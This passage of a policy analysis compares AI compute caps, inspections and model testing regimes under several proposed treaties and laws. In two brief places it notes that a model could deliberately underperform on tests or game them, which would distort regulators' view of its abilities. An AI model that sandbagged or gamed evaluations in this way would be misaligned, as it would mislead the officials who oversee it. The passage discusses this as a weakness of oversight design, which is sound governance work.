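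With *p* at one in a thousand and *d* at 90%, the ban is the better choice only if the harm is more than about 10,000 times the value of a harmless model. If the model is worth $50 million, the harm must exceed roughly $500 billion. Someone worried about a serious cyberattack will therefore prefer testing, while someone worried about human extinction will prefer the ban at almost any value of *p*. The formula assumes that inspectors enforce the ban perfectly, which favors the ban, and that tests never block a harmless model, which favors testing. Better tests alone won't settle the argument, because raising *d* from 90% to 99% makes the required harm ten times larger, and extinction still exceeds it.

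Caps also miss efficient models, as the chemistry example shows, and they will miss more as algorithms improve. Evaluation agencies that use FLOP to choose which models to test have the same problem, although they lose only some weeks of work if they pick a harmless model.

Intrusion is the objection that matters most to governments. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Both sides of the missile treaties kept other nuclear weapons, so those treaties are not counterexamples. Under a cap, the United States and China would each have to hold back a technology for which neither has an obvious replacement, and let the other's officials check compliance.

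Defenders of inspection reply in two ways. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes reducing the intrusion with special-purpose hardware and a jointly checked data centre that prevents secrets from leaking. AI Frontiers would accept the intrusion so that whole-lab inspection could start sooner, without such tools. Both replies address whether inspection can work, but neither gives an example of a great power accepting it for a technology like AI.

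Evaluation and auditing can at least begin under national law. Anna August wants governments to require companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their test environments as well as their released products. In one of her audits, a university's chatbot for general questions had been opening students' personal records, a failure that a chip inspector would never come across. The engineers fixed the problem without recording it, because no rule required a record.

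She doubts that a pause will happen, because no company or country can risk stopping first. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against a treaty, which is meant to make the parties stop together and let each see that the others have stopped.

### Designs that combine the two

#### Audits above a threshold

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, auditors of a project above the threshold would examine the model, the company's information security and its governance. Each audit can partly make up for gaps in the others. If testers miss a dangerous ability, strong security may still prevent the model's theft, and a governance audit may reveal whether managers would act on bad news.

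The current network of AI safety institutes is poorly suited to the power to pause projects that the treaty would give it. The American institute now answers informally to the White House, so the president could easily end up deciding whether to pause an American project. A treaty could give the institutes independence and legal authority, but that would make them very different organisations from today's.

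Other proposals in the same review add a tier between regulated and prohibited models, which only a shared laboratory could develop. Under Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, only a joint laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The general-purpose model in the example could exist only inside that laboratory. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would replace the numbers with "tolerable" and "unacceptable" levels of risk. Officials would then need an evaluator to judge a model's risk before the model existed.

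#### Article XIII

In the MIRI draft, tests serve mainly to keep the cap up to date. Under Article XIII, the technical body may test any model that developers train within the limits, at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. The results help it decide whether to revise the limits on training and chip clusters, the rules on chip use or the research bans. Scher and colleagues want the body to learn how capable a model becomes with a given amount of computing, and to notice when a new way of prompting makes an old model much better.

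It is easier to use tests to check whether a compute cap is still low enough than to certify a model as safe. Suppose models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP score 40% on a test of AI research skill in the treaty's first year and 70% in the second. The test may be a mediocre measure of research skill, but the rise suggests that methods or data are improving despite the research ban and that the cap should come down. However, a model that deliberately underperforms would make the cap look safer than it is, and the error would be hard to see in the trend.

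The technical body's duty to pass everything to both governments is also a problem here, because a full report on how a model designs nerve agents would itself be dangerous. Article XIII provides for a summary of the results, and negotiators should give that rule precedence over the duty to share everything.

Scher and colleagues also recommend that governments build up testing before any treaty exists. Their proposals include a cross-government team in the United States to assess models, and cooperation with China on common evaluation standards for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They evidently consider tests useful, but not a reason to let training continue.

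#### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes American legislation instead. Under the proposal, as described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside each company. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training.

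That last power brings the plan closer to an inspection body than existing agencies are, because officials could act before a model is finished. They would still decide through an administrative process, based on a judgement of risk rather than a number known beforehand.

The plan also includes a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14. If a company needs 60 days to train and test each model, it could go through about six generations a year with no wait, about five with a 14-day wait, and between two and three with a 90-day wait. Checking compliance requires knowing what a model is doing inside the company, which embedded evaluators could see but someone counting chips could not.

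A waiting period doesn't limit how much better each generation of models is, so Amodei also wants rules on how fast abilities advance across the industry. Regulators would need to measure those abilities, and models that game tests would distort the results. An inspection body avoids this problem by measuring FLOP, which a model can't fake, though it is a cruder guide to ability.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports parts of Amodei's plan, including letting states pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm. But he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, embedded evaluators could confirm that a company had followed its procedures even if its model was still dangerous.

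The plan does not provide for inspections between the United States and China. Amodei wants to keep China behind through export controls, a block on its remote use of data centres and better security for American models, while seeking cooperation on safety. American companies might slow down under such a law, but China would have to rely on the US government's assurance that they had.

#### The Just Security model

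Other lawyers and researchers would regulate the whole process instead of a single checkpoint. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the legal website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that people can verify, report on and independently audit. An auditor who follows a project from the start is more likely to notice a problem than a tester who receives the finished model. For a treaty, it matters who appoints the auditor, because an independent firm that satisfies an American court may not satisfy the Chinese government.

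The example runs would fare very differently under these designs:

| Design | General-purpose model, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chemistry model, 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Refused | Probably approved, then monitored and perhaps tested |
| EU AI Act | Below the level at which safety tests are automatic | Probably not a general-purpose model |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audited if above the agreed threshold | Audited only if the threshold is very low |
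| Amodei's plan | Probably too small to count as frontier | Probably too small to count as frontier |

None of them deals well with the chemistry model. A rule for dangerous subjects that applied to training runs of any size would suit it better than a cap or a frontier testing programme.

### One agency or two?

Combining inspection and testing in one agency has practical advantages. Whoever adjusts the cap needs test results, and both jobs require secure computers and some of the same scarce experts. Unexpectedly high test scores can also be a sign that someone is violating the treaty.

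The strongest reason to separate inspection bodies from agencies that test models is that their findings differ in how open they are to dispute. A hostile government can check an inspector's report that a hall contains 400 undeclared chips, but competent people disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. If the same officials issued both kinds of finding, a government accused of hiding chips could point to their last contested judgement and call the whole agency biased.

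The two jobs also require different relationships with companies. Evaluators depend on developers to explain how a model works and to report failures early. A developer will be less open if its evaluator may also accuse its government of breaking a treaty. And an agency that has cleared a model has a stake in that model being safe. The United States had a related problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body.

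Inspection and testing couldn't be completely separate under a cap, however. The United States and China would not let each other's national agencies supply the tests used to decide when to lower the limit, so the treaty needs some testers of its own. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new, purpose-built inspectorate over extra duties for the IAEA. That inspectorate could include a small testing division with its own staff, which would advise on the cap but take no part in deciding whether a state had cheated. National agencies and the EU could still decide whether to release permitted models, since they already have contacts with developers and the EU can recall a product.
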